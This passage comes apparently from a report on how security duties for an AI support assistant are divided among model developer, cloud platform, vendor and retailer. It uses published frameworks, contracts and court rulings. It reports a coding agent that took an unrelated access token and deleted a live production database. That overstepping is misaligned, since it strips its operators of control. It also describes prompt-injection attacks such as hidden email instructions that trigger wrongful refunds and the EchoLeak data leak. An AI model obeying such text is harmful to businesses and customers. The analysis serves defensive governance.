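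The developer must also keep the documentation up to date, but Article 53 doesn't set a notice period for replacing the model. A vendor that wants 30 days to test each new version has to negotiate for them, perhaps using the AICM's suggested contract terms. The retailer has even less to rely on, because the developer owes this documentation to companies that build on the model, not to their customers.

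### Are the requirements too general to test?

One objection to baselines like EN 304 223 is that nobody can test whether a company meets them. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure", but doesn't specify which attacks, how many attempts, or how many failures are acceptable. Another provision requires operators to apply controls to the risks they have found, considering cost and their own risk tolerance. A company with a high tolerance could meet this with very few controls, and an assessor would have few grounds to object.

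The objection doesn't apply to every provision. Developers must publish a cryptographic hash for each model component they release to others. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file, so an assessor can check it in seconds. Developers and operators must also publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Many other provisions require an inventory, a plan or a risk assessment. An assessor can easily confirm that these exist, but judging their quality is much harder.

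Defenders of general rules can argue that exact ones would soon be obsolete. Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and took four years. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a post written before the standard was published, cites it as an example of how slow the process is. Precise tests fixed at the start would probably have done little to address assistants that can pay refunds. Even CIS, which revises its cloud benchmark often, has had to drop rules on passwords and encryption.

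But CIS did write those rules, and customers could use them until they went out of date. This suggests that exact tests belong in a separate document that a small group can revise quickly, rather than in the law or the main standard. ETSI and the EU both seem to have planned for this, with TS 104 216 and prEN 18282 supplying the detail. ETSI also announced a report with "more prescriptive specifications" for generative AI, but ETSI (2026) describes the report's focus as deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright, so it may not help much with the refund tool.

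How soon a test becomes outdated also depends on what it measures. Provision 5.1.2-6 limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs to function. An assessor could test this on the retailer's assistant by using its account to request an order that doesn't belong to the person who sent the email. The database would return or refuse the order regardless of which model the vendor uses, so ETSI could write such a test now with little risk that the next model would make it useless. A test of provision 5.1.2-2 would become outdated much sooner, because emails that fool today's model may not fool the next one, and attackers will write new ones. For that provision, the defenders of general rules have the better argument, but without an agreed method two assessors could examine the same assistant and disagree about whether it meets the standard.

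## How is responsibility divided between AI providers and customers?

For an ordinary support assistant, the AI Act leaves the retailer, vendor, cloud platform and developer to settle most of their security duties by contract. They could start from one of several published shared-responsibility models. In April 2026, Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* argued that it was unclear who had to fix flaws in AI systems and agents, and called for a model like the one cloud computing has. Microsoft already had one by then, and a more detailed one appeared in May. But the four companies can't simply adopt any of the published models, because each leaves some duties vague or assigns them to a company that can't carry them out.

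### Layers, scopes and roles

Microsoft divides AI systems into three layers (platform, application and usage), and its general rule is that whoever performs a task is responsible for its security. The customer's share therefore depends on what it buys. With a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft is responsible for the model, the application, its plugins and its safety systems, according to its *Artificial Intelligence overview*. On a development platform such as Azure AI, the customer chooses the model, writes the prompts, connects its business systems and is responsible for the application's safety systems. A customer that builds its own model on rented servers must also secure the model, according to a Microsoft e-book.

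Microsoft expects AI customers to train their staff and make sure someone reviews the output, in addition to the duties every cloud customer keeps. Review is reasonable when an employee drafts a letter with Copilot, but it defeats the purpose of an assistant that answers mail by itself.

AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which dates from October 2023 (AWS News, *Securing generative AI*, 2023), sorts customers' systems into five scopes by how much of the model and its data the organisation owns. Someone who uses a public chatbot is in Scope 1, and a company that trains its own model is in Scope 5. The retailer is in Scope 2, because it uses a business application with AI built in. The vendor is in Scope 3, because it builds its own application on someone else's model. AWS's example of Scope 3 is also a customer support chatbot. AWS advises a company in Scope 2 to examine its supplier's safeguards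 and contract terms, and a company in Scope 3 to do its own threat modelling.

Amazon added a second matrix, for agents, in November 2025 (AWS News, *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, 2025). It separates agency, which is what an agent is allowed to do, from autonomy, which is how far it can act without a person. An agent might have many powers but need approval each time it uses one. Agents in Scope 1 can only read, those in Scope 2 need approval for every change, those in Scope 3 act alone once a person has started them, and those in Scope 4 start themselves.

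The assistant fits Scope 3 best because it pays refunds without approval, although anyone with an email address can start it. For Scope 3, AWS recommends that the agent have its own identity, that its tools run in isolation, and that the organisation log all its actions. AWS's current summary, the *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, adds an off switch. AWS addresses this advice to "organizations", so the retailer and the vendor would still have to decide who provides the switch.

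The AICM, the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue of controls, fits a chain of companies better because it records which of five roles must act on each control. The roles are model provider, cloud service provider, orchestrated service provider (which supplies the platform that connects models to a business), application provider and AI customer. Several roles can own the same control, so companies must still agree on how to divide the work. Control STA-05 requires them to "delineate the shared ownership" of all the other controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends a written matrix for this, with specific roles, responsibilities and escalation contacts.

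The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has published the most detailed division. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which its governing board approved on 26 May, has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. It also has eight roles, such as data provider and application developer, and four operating models. Three of these are AI versions of the SaaS, PaaS and IaaS cloud models, and the fourth is a platform for building agents. CoSAI points out that one system will probably combine several operating models. For example, the retailer buys the assistant as SaaS, while the vendor uses the cloud platform as PaaS.

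| Company | Microsoft's layer | Amazon's scope for generative AI | AICM role | CoSAI roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | AI platform | Scope 5 | Model provider | Model provider |
| Cloud platform | AI platform | None as a host | Cloud service provider, orchestrated service provider | AI platform provider, AI model serving |
| Software vendor | AI application | Scope 3 | Application provider | Application developer, agentic platform provider |
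| Retailer | AI usage | Scope 2 | AI customer | AI system governance, AI system users, data provider |

Unlike Microsoft, CoSAI also recognises the dual position of a company like the vendor, which is both a provider and a customer.

### Four tests for a division of duties

The cloud breaches suggest four tests for any of these models:

1. Every duty belongs to someone.
2. One party is accountable for each duty, even if others help.
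3. That party can act on it.
4. That party can see the evidence it needs.

The Exchange Online customers illustrate the last two, because they couldn't stop the forged tokens and many couldn't see the log that would have revealed the theft.

Microsoft's rule assigns responsibility to whoever performs a task, which works well because that party can usually change how the task is done. The rule is weaker at naming one accountable party. On its development platform, Microsoft "shares responsibility with the customer for model design, tuning, and integration", but it also lists fine-tuning and integration as the customer's.

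CoSAI noted that AWS had no published shared-responsibility model for AI, but the documentation for Bedrock, AWS's platform for calling models, contains parts of one. According to *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS responds to incidents in the service itself, and customers respond to incidents on their side. *Configuration and vulnerability analysis in Amazon Bedrock* is less useful because it calls configuration and IT controls "a shared responsibility" and links to the general cloud model, which predates AI agents.

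CoSAI makes the second test its central principle: "There should be exactly one accountable party per activity to prevent overlaps." Its summary matrix seems to contradict this. The matrix has one customer cell and one provider cell for each of the 20 combinations of layer and operating model. All 20 provider cells read "Provider-managed", which means the provider owns and operates the layer and the customer inherits its controls. But seven of the customer cells read "Customer-owned", which means the customer has full accountability and the provider offers no default controls, so the two labels can't both be true of the same thing. Another 11 customer cells read "Shared".

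CoSAI's more detailed tables are much better. They assign exactly one accountable party to each of 17 components, such as compute infrastructure and integration security. However, they leave out some important duties. CoSAI complains that hospitals can't tell who validates a changed model, but none of the 17 rows covers testing an application after its model changes. None covers incident notice either, although CoSAI's description of the platform provider includes notice of incidents on the platform. For the rest of incident response, CoSAI suggests attaching the framework to a chatbot and asking it "Who owns detection, containment, eradication, and lessons learned?", but two companies that did this could get different answers.

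Some assignments also go to companies that can't carry them out. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for content filtering and the customer's organisation responsible for it. In this kind of table, the responsible party normally does the work and the accountable party answers for the result. In the assistant's case, the content filter runs on the cloud platform, so the model's developer would answer for a filter it doesn't operate, and the retailer would have to run one it can't access. The assignment makes more sense when the model's developer also hosts it.

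CoSAI covers evidence more thoroughly than Microsoft or Amazon. It lists the minimum documents to request from each type of supplier. A model provider should supply the results of staged attacks and information about its training data, among other things, and a cloud platform should supply an audit report and a summary of its penetration tests. These documents would help the vendor choose suppliers, but they wouldn't help the retailer investigate a suspicious refund, because the minimum doesn't include activity logs. CoSAI does recommend elsewhere that the application developer keep those logs.

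### Splitting a system into components

The contradictions in CoSAI's summary matrix mostly disappear when each layer is split into its components. For example, when a customer rents bare servers and runs its own model on them, the summary marks the platform layer as both customer-owned and provider-managed. In the detailed breakdown, CoSAI assigns the operating system, the software that runs the model, the guardrails and the monitoring to the customer, and the computing hardware, storage and networking to the provider. Each of these components can have one accountable party.

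The same method works on many duties that look shared. The retailer and the vendor might say they share responsibility for the refund limit, but the retailer chooses the amount and the vendor writes the code that enforces it. The retailer is accountable if it sets the limit at $2,000 by mistake, and the vendor is accountable if the limit is $200 and the assistant pays $2,000. Companies can keep splitting a duty this way until each part is controlled by only one of them.

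Dividing responsibility fails when two companies shape one component and nobody can separate their contributions. Suppose an application developer fine-tunes a provider's model on past support emails, and the new model becomes too willing to grant refunds. The cause might be the developer's examples, the provider's original training or the way they interact. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning but assigns the work to the application developer, so the provider would have to answer for examples it may never have seen.

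Splitting responsibility also fails when every component works as its owner intended but the system still produces the wrong result. Suppose the assistant requests a $150 refund, and the retailer's payment system pays it but takes too long to confirm. The vendor's software reports a timeout to the model, which tries again, and the customer gets $300. An investigator looking for a failed component may not find one, because both refunds are below the ceiling, the payment system is slow but not broken, and retrying is a reasonable response to the reported timeout.

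The best remedy is to treat the assembled assistant as a separate component and make the vendor accountable for it. The vendor chose the parts and could have prevented the second payment by giving each refund a unique number, so that the payment system would reject a duplicate. CoSAI comes close to this by making the application developer accountable for an application's design. But for the most independent agents, it departs from its own principle by giving the agent platform's provider and the application developer "shared accountability".

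### A division for the assistant

The table below applies the four tests to eight duties. For each duty, it lists the one accountable company and what that company needs from the others.

| Duty | Accountable | Reason | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: keeping out poisoned material | Model developer | Only the developer chooses the data and can retrain the model | Reports of strange behaviour |
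| Model updates: testing a new version before the assistant uses it | Software vendor | Only the vendor can test the model with the assistant's prompts and tools | Notice from the developer, and the old version until testing ends |
| Hosting: protecting the servers and the stored model | Cloud platform | It runs the servers, and the other companies can't reach them | A vendor that keeps its access key secret |
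| Tool permissions: limiting what the assistant can search, send and refund | Software vendor | It writes the code that carries out tool requests | The retailer's refund policy |
| Input filtering: screening emails and order notes for hidden instructions | Software vendor | Its software collects the text and knows where each piece came from | A general content filter from the cloud platform |
| Order data: deciding which records the assistant may use | Retailer | It collected the data and knows what support staff need | Settings in the vendor's product that enforce its decisions |
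| Logs: recording prompts, tool requests and replies | Software vendor | All of them pass through its software | The retailer's rules on how long to keep them |
| Incident notice: telling the retailer about any incident that affects the assistant | Software vendor | It is the only supplier with a contract with the retailer | Early notice from the cloud platform and the developer |

Tool permissions are the easiest of the vendor's duties to justify. AWS, like David C, recommends fixed limits outside the model. Only the vendor can write these limits, and all it needs from anyone else is the retailer's policy.

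The published models disagree about who is responsible for filtering. An article from RSA Conference assigns prompt filtering to the application provider and runtime guardrails to the orchestrated service provider. Microsoft expects both the platform and the application to have a safety system. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for content filtering in one table, but lists input validation and output filtering among the application developer's responsibilities. These sources may mean different kinds of filter. A cloud platform can block hate speech without any information about the retailer. But a filter can't recognise that a request for last week's orders is out of place in a delivery note unless it has data identifying the text as a delivery note, and the vendor's software has that data.

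CoSAI recommends logging each tool call with its details, each time a person overrides the agent, and attempts to cross the agent's boundaries. These logs would contain customers' names and addresses, so the retailer should decide how long the vendor keeps them. The retailer must also be able to read them. Otherwise it would be accountable for the order data without being able to see what the assistant does with it, much like the Exchange Online customers who lacked the right licence.

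The vendor is accountable for five of the eight duties because it is the only company that deals with both the retailer and the model's suppliers. It may also be the smallest company in the chain, and its position is weakest on model updates. If the developer replaces the model without notice, the vendor is accountable for tests it had no chance to run. Reassigning duties in the table can't solve this, because the developer can't test an assistant it has never seen. The vendor needs a promise of advance notice from the developer, or from the cloud platform if it gets the model there.

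### What contracts add

A published division of responsibility isn't binding until the parties put it in a contract. CoSAI acknowledges that its framework doesn't set consequences for failure and leaves these to law, contracts and company policy. The group recommends adding responsibility tables to suppliers' contracts in the first month of a 90-day programme, which is optimistic for a small company that has to accept its supplier's standard terms.

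Some standard terms divide duties between the provider and the customer. Microsoft says its Product Terms clarify how operational and compliance responsibilities are split. For a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft manages the infrastructure, the model and the built-in safety systems, and the customer is responsible for appropriate use, access controls and user education. Microsoft also promises not to train foundation models on customer data without permission, and customers may not deliberately bypass the safety filters.

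The AICM's control on service agreements, STA-11, is a useful yardstick for terms like these. It lists ten subjects that Cloud Security Alliance thinks every service agreement must cover:

- the scope and location of the service
- security requirements, including the division of responsibility
- how the supplier manages changes
- logging and monitoring
- incident management and communication
- the right to audit
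- termination
- interoperability and portability
- data privacy
- operational resilience

Microsoft's summary of its Product Terms covers the scope of the services, the division of responsibility and the use of customer data. It doesn't mention notice of model changes, incident notice, audit rights or compensation. The full terms or the accompanying Data Protection Addendum may cover these subjects, so a customer should check both. Microsoft updates the terms regularly and advises customers to review them periodically, so a customer would have to notice for itself if an update changed its responsibilities.

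STA-11's ten subjects do not include indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's losses. Suppose a faulty search tool leaks customer records and costs the retailer $400,000, but the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of $30,000. The responsibility table correctly names the vendor as accountable, but the retailer still pays $370,000. A retailer that wants the vendor to cover the losses it is accountable for has to negotiate the cap and the indemnity along with the duties. It should also check whether the vendor has insurance, since a small company may be unable to pay what it promised.

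The retailer can't rely on promises that the developer or the cloud platform makes to the vendor, unless the vendor passes them on. For that reason AWS advises companies in the vendor's position to check the legal terms of both the platform and the model. The notice periods in the contracts also have to be compatible. If the developer gives the vendor 30 days' notice of a new model and the vendor has promised the retailer the same 30 days, the vendor has no time to test the model before announcing the change. Delays in reporting incidents can also add up. If each company has three days to inform the next, the retailer could hear about a fault nine days after the developer does, because the report has to pass through the cloud platform and the vendor.

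Suppliers can also change the arrangement after the customer has built on it. *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, an angry post from the security research firm Securosis, describes a case from June 2026. Companies had used Bedrock partly because AWS guaranteed that model developers would never see their data. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it required customers to agree to share their prompts and outputs. Anthropic could keep these for 30 days and have people review them, which it described as a safety measure against new attacks. AWS let customers consent through a single account-wide setting.

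Securosis accepts that the customer is responsible for its own configuration, but objects that AWS gave no warning and hadn't yet published instructions for blocking the setting. It also reports that AWS said the data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic said data from Bedrock would stay in the customer's AWS environment. The writer thinks both statements might be true if Anthropic's staff read the data where AWS stores it.

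A vendor could avoid the change by not using the new models, but the setting is in the vendor's account, and the order data belongs to the retailer. If an engineer at the vendor agreed to the sharing to try a better model, the developer's staff might be able to read the names and addresses of the retailer's customers before the retailer knew. The retailer could guard against this with a contract term that bars the vendor from giving any new company access to order data without written consent.

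### Do providers write these divisions in their own favour?

Technology companies wrote many of these models, and these companies benefit if customers take more of the blame. Microsoft and Amazon describe the limits of their own duties. CoSAI (2026) lists the technology companies Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors to its framework. Microsoft also recommends that companies start with products like Copilot because these minimise the customer's responsibility. That may be good advice, but customers who follow it reduce their duties by buying more from Microsoft.

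Their defenders can reply that the divisions mostly assign responsibility to whoever has control. The CoSAI framework also gives some unwelcome duties to its own contributors. Anthropic and Meta both develop models, and the framework makes model providers accountable for a model's safety systems and for documenting its known weaknesses. It also moves accountability away from users as agents become more independent. The companies that build these systems know best how they work, so a division written without them would probably contain more mistakes.

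*The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, compares the model provider to a car manufacturer and the user to a driver, who is ultimately responsible for how the car is driven. The comparison works for an employee who asks a chatbot to write something illegal. It fits the retailer less well, because a driver has a speedometer and a brake, while the retailer has no equivalent unless the vendor provides logs and a way to switch off the refund tool.

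Control is a fair basis for dividing duties, but providers decide how much control their customers get. Microsoft says that an AI provider may offer a security control as a customer setting. Once it does, the customer is responsible for the choice, as AWS's customers were for the data-sharing setting in Bedrock. A provider can move a duty to its customers by adding a setting, even if few of them know it exists. Snowflake did much the same by making a second login factor optional, before it changed the default. The retailer could reasonably ask its vendor to deliver the assistant with refunds turned off, searches restricted to the sender's own orders and data sharing blocked. The retailer would then be responsible only for the restrictions it chose to loosen.

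## Who answers for prompt injection and for an agent's actions?

A retailer can keep every safe default and still receive an email that gets past them. The companies behind the assistant then have to settle who repairs what and who pays for the damage. CoSAI works through a similar case, in which a prompt injection bypasses a customer-facing chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database.

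CoSAI holds four parties accountable, each for a different safeguard:

- The model provider answers for how easily the model falls for prompt injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The cloud platform answers for protections that contain the damage, such as keeping its customers' processes apart.
- The application developer answers for checking inputs and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data.
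- The organisation that deploys the chatbot answers for classifying its data, defining which data the chatbot may reach, and having a plan for incidents.

Without such a list, according to CoSAI, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud platform points to its customer, and the application team cites the model's limits. The list lets repairs start before anyone admits fault. After a leak from the retailer's assistant, the vendor would restrict the search tool, the retailer would review which records the assistant needs, the developer would add the failure to its tests, and the cloud platform would confirm that no other customer's data had leaked.

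The list doesn't settle who pays. Suppose the leak costs the retailer $100,000 and all four safeguards were weak. The retailer could argue that the vendor owes the full amount, because its access controls should have stopped the leak whatever the model did. The vendor could argue for four equal shares. CoSAI offers no way to choose between them, since it leaves liability to law and contracts.

If David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, the model provider is responsible for a weakness it can reduce but not remove. It can still fully meet its duty to document that weakness.

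In an appendix, CoSAI assigns responsibility for each part of the prompt according to its source. When a customer rents a finished application, the customer answers for user input, and the application developer answers for the standing instructions and any documents the software retrieves. The retailer would then seem to be responsible for a hidden instruction in an email, while the vendor would be responsible for the same instruction in a gift message, because the search tool retrieves it. But the retailer is no better able to clean emails than gift messages, and the vendor's software collects both. CoSAI's main text handles this better by making the application developer accountable for checking inputs.

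### Who could have stopped a wrongful refund most cheaply?

One way to assign responsibility among the companies is to ask which could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a stranger's email contains a hidden instruction that leads the assistant to send the stranger a $200 refund for someone else's order.

Only the model provider can change the model, and one improvement would protect every application built on it. That is a good reason to expect the provider to keep improving the model, but a weaker reason to hold it responsible for this refund. To prevent the refund, the provider would have had to train a model that never follows a well-disguised instruction, which nobody knows how to do. The provider also has no record of who placed which order.

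The application provider granted the assistant its access. With a few lines of code, the vendor could have made the refund tool refuse any request whose sender isn't the person who placed the order. That might take an engineer two days, and it would protect every retailer that rents the product, whatever text the model produced. The Center for Internet Security's *Securing the Integration Protocol*, which introduces its guide to MCP, states that "a model request is not an authorization decision". The server or gateway that receives the request has to enforce the limits.

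The retailer, as the vendor's customer, chose to let software pay refunds. It could have had an employee approve each one, but 1,000 refunds a month at two minutes each would take about 33 hours. It could also have turned refunds off, but it would have lost much of the reason for renting the assistant. It couldn't have added the missing check, because it has no access to the vendor's code.

So the vendor could have prevented this refund at by far the lowest cost. The answer changes if a buyer hides an instruction in an email to get $200 back for a parcel that he ordered himself and has already received. The vendor's check finds that the order is his and lets the refund through. The cheapest protection is then a rule that nobody gets a refund before returning the goods, and the retailer sets the refund policy. If the vendor's product can enforce such a rule and the retailer left it off, the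 retailer should bear the loss.

The developer, too, is sometimes the party that can prevent harm most easily. If it replaces the model without notice and the new model's replies contain false promises, no simple check in the vendor's code would catch them. Warning the vendor would take the developer almost no effort and would give the vendor time to test.

One objection to judging responsibility this way is that the missing check always looks obvious after the incident, although the vendor may have had hundreds of possible checks to consider and no way of knowing which one it would need. The ranked list of threats described earlier helps answer this objection, because a vendor that had written "hidden instructions make the assistant issue refunds" can hardly call the attack a surprise. Another objection is that a developer that is never held responsible for successful attacks has less reason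 to make its models resist them. Vendors could give developers a reason by choosing models that resist better, but only if developers publish comparable test results.

The test is also less decisive when several companies omitted a cheap precaution. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident from late April 2026 that involved no attacker. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using a Cursor coding agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When its credentials failed, the agent took an access token from a file unrelated to its task. The token worked on PocketOS's cloud account, and the agent deleted the storage that held the live database.

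PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach. Cursor could have made the agent ask before any command that destroys data, and the cloud provider could have delayed the deletion or asked for confirmation. Each of these safeguards is cheap, and any of them might have saved the database. It is reasonable to expect each company to add its own, but comparing their costs won't identify one company that should pay for the loss.

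### One flaw that a vendor fixed, and others that vendors refused

According to Willison (2025), the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025 about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail and files. The flaw, which Aim called EchoLeak, meant that an email from a stranger could lead Copilot to send private company data to an attacker without the recipient clicking anything.

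Microsoft handled EchoLeak like any other serious software flaw. It fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*, which gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. In June, Microsoft rated the flaw critical in an advisory and told customers they didn't need to do anything, SecurityWeek reported.

Microsoft could hardly have refused to make the repair, because its own published division of responsibility assigns it the application and safety systems of a finished product like Copilot, and no customer could have repaired them. The repair still took about four months, and customers learned of the danger only after it was over.

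Other vendors have been less willing to accept responsibility. The Security Boulevard article that called for a shared-responsibility model reports that researchers at its author's company found flaws in several AI tools over six to eight months. Outsiders could use the flaws to steal data, exploit AI browsers or plant false information in an assistant's memory. The vendors "almost universally" replied that the flaws were not their problem. They accepted responsibility for the security of the model itself but put prompt injection, user error and browser weaknesses outside the scope of their security programmes.

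The article doesn't name a vendor or a product, so nobody else can check whether the refusals were fair. Its author also works for a company that looks for such flaws. Some refusals may have been justified. If the retailer's vendor complained to the model's developer about the wrongful refund, the developer could reasonably reply that the vendor should have checked who placed the order. A company that sells a finished AI browser couldn't give that reply, because it also wrote the application and decided what the model could reach.

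The author's proposal doesn't settle the dispute either. He divides AI into software, platform and infrastructure, and makes vendors responsible for areas such as "platform integrity" and "interface safety". He doesn't assign prompt injection to anyone, so a vendor could accept the whole scheme and still reject the next prompt injection report.

### Why a vulnerability number fits a model badly

EchoLeak is number CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known software flaw its own number. Researchers, vendors and customers can use the number to make sure they mean the same flaw, and administrators can check whether their company's version is affected.

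That comparison is impossible for Copilot, because GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists it as an exclusively hosted service, with a dash in place of a version number. The same is true of any cloud service that the provider updates itself. The CVE number still has some use as a public notice. According to the record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation in June 2025.

The category in the record is a worse fit. Microsoft's entry puts EchoLeak under CWE-74, a general class of flaw in which software fails to neutralise "special elements" before passing text to another component. In SQL injection, a special element can be a quotation mark, which a program can make harmless. An instruction hidden in an email consists of ordinary words, so the software has no special character to neutralise.

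Giving a flaw a number also implies that the flaw has clear boundaries. When a programmer corrects a faulty line of code, the flaw is gone from the new version, and a tester can confirm it. But suppose the developer trains its model to ignore the email that fooled the retailer's assistant, and an attacker then rewords the email so that it works one time in a hundred. Nobody has a clear rule for whether this is the old flaw, a new one that needs its own number, or an unlucky result from a model that works as well as anyone can make it.

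It is also unclear whether the flaw is in the model or in the applications that use it. If 500 applications use the same model, a hidden instruction might work on all of them but do damage only in the 40 that let the model reach private data or money. Assigning one vulnerability number to the model would alarm the companies behind the other 460 for little reason, while assigning separate numbers to the applications would hide the common cause. Willison wrote that EchoLeak was a variant of an attack he had already seen in a dozen products.

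He says these attacks combine access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. This helps explain why a CVE number worked fairly well for EchoLeak, where the flaw was a specific way for data to leave one product and Microsoft could close it. The retailer's vendor could do the same for a refund tool that doesn't check who placed the order, and anyone could test the fix. The model would still be prone to following instructions in an email, which is hard to capture in a CVE entry.

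Microsoft itself assigned EchoLeak's CVE number. A vendor that considers prompt injection out of scope has little reason to assign one, so the CVE list is probably a better guide to which vendors accept such reports than to which products are safest.

### From L0 to L5

Blaming an agent's user makes less sense the more the agent does on its own. CoSAI expresses this in six levels of autonomy, adapted from the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles. The last column shows which party CoSAI holds accountable for the agent's behaviour at each level.

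| Level | What a person does | CoSAI's example | Accountable party |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, no automation | Everything, with information from the system | Search | User or organisation |
| L1, human-initiated | Starts each action | Code completion | User or organisation |
| L2, human-approved | Approves plans before the agent carries them out | Document drafting | Application developer |
| L3, human-supervised | Watches while the agent works within limits | Automated testing | Application developer |
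| L4, human-on-loop | Deals only with exceptions | Scheduled reports | Application developer and agentic provider |
| L5, full autonomy | Reviews the results afterwards | Research agents | Application developer and agentic provider |

The agentic provider is the company that supplies the platform the agent runs on. At L2 and L3, it has to provide reliable monitoring and a way to enforce limits, which the application developer configures. At L4 and L5, the organisation using the agent remains accountable for setting the limits of the agent's independence and deciding when a person must step in.

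The required evidence also increases with the level. At L2 and L3, CoSAI wants companies to run quarterly tests of their means of overriding an agent. At L4 and L5, it wants them to test the off switch every month or after each deployment.

The retailer's assistant answers mail and pays refunds by itself, and employees see only the cases it can't handle, so it is at L4. If the vendor requires an employee to confirm refunds over $50, those refunds are at L2 while smaller ones stay at L4. CoSAI tells organisations to classify each agent, but classifying each action would be more accurate here, because a single label would misstate how closely people watch either the small refunds or the large ones.

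CoSAI's change of accountability between L1 and L2 is debatable. It holds the user or organisation accountable at the lowest levels because a person must start or approve every operation. At L2, a person still approves the agent's plans, but accountability for the agent's behaviour moves to the application developer. Suppose the assistant proposes a fraudulent $150 refund and an employee of the retailer confirms it. The vendor should be accountable if its screen showed only the amount and a green button, but the retailer should be accountable if the screen showed that the order belonged to someone else.

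The shared accountability at L4 and L5 conflicts with CoSAI's rule of one accountable party. The conflict affects the retailer only if the vendor builds the assistant on another company's agent platform, because a vendor that wrote its own agent software fills both roles. If the off switch on such a platform fails, the platform's provider can say that the vendor connected it wrongly, the vendor can say that the switch was faulty, and both can cite CoSAI's text.

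Splitting the duty would restore the rule. The platform's provider would answer for whether the switch stops an agent when the vendor uses it as documented, and the vendor would answer for connecting it and for the assistant as a whole. A customer most needs to know whom to call when the causes of an independent agent's mistakes are hard to separate, though that difficulty may be why CoSAI chose to share accountability. CoSAI seems aware of the problem at L5, where it advises organisations to demand contract clauses on accountability from the agentic provider.

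### What a tribunal made of Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him that he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page stating that passengers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to give him the reduction.

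He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. According to the tribunal's decision of 14 February 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, read this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

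Rivers also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on the linked page, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The retailer can conclude that blaming the software won't work if its assistant promises a customer something false. But the decision leaves most of the harder questions open. CoSAI cites it as a court ruling, but it came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind courts. Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but didn't say how much testing would have been enough. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so a company with clear terms might do better. Nobody asked whether the airline could recover the money from a supplier.

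Moffatt was also honest. CoSAI mentions another customer, who manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. He would have trouble convincing a tribunal that he had reasonably relied on the offer. For the same reason, someone who tricks the retailer's assistant into promising $200 has a poor claim to the money. The customers whose addresses leak in a similar attack would have much stronger claims, because they did nothing wrong.

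### Later rulings

A German court took a similar view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that Google argued users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. A man named Liang had asked an AI system about a university, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, it offered to compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan. According to Sixth Tone, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that an AI can't make legally binding statements of intent, and that the developer hadn't authorised it to speak for the company. Neither side appealed. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou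 AI Hallucination Case* describes the approach as fault-based liability.

The rulings conflict less than they appear to. None of them treats the software as a party that can be held responsible, and their facts differ. Air Canada put a chatbot on its site to explain its fares, while the promise to Liang was unrelated to the service he was using. The retailer's position is much closer to Air Canada's, because it uses the assistant to tell customers about their orders and refunds.

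The first US federal appeals court ruling on agents that act for users came on 4 August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity makes a browser with an agent that can shop on Amazon for the user, and Amazon accused the company of breaking a federal anti-hacking law. The law applies to whoever accesses a computer without permission, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. The Ninth Circuit called the agent "a tool, not a person" and found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It lifted a temporary ban on the agent and left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

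A vendor probably can't use this ruling to pass responsibility to its customers. The decision depended on the user's own browser communicating with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only sent instructions to that browser. The software behind the retailer's assistant connects directly to the order records, and National Law Review lists this kind of connection among the facts that could lead to a different result. The court also declined to decide whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, "including tort claims", as quoted in Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). A dispute over a leak would probably start in tort law, which covers negligence.

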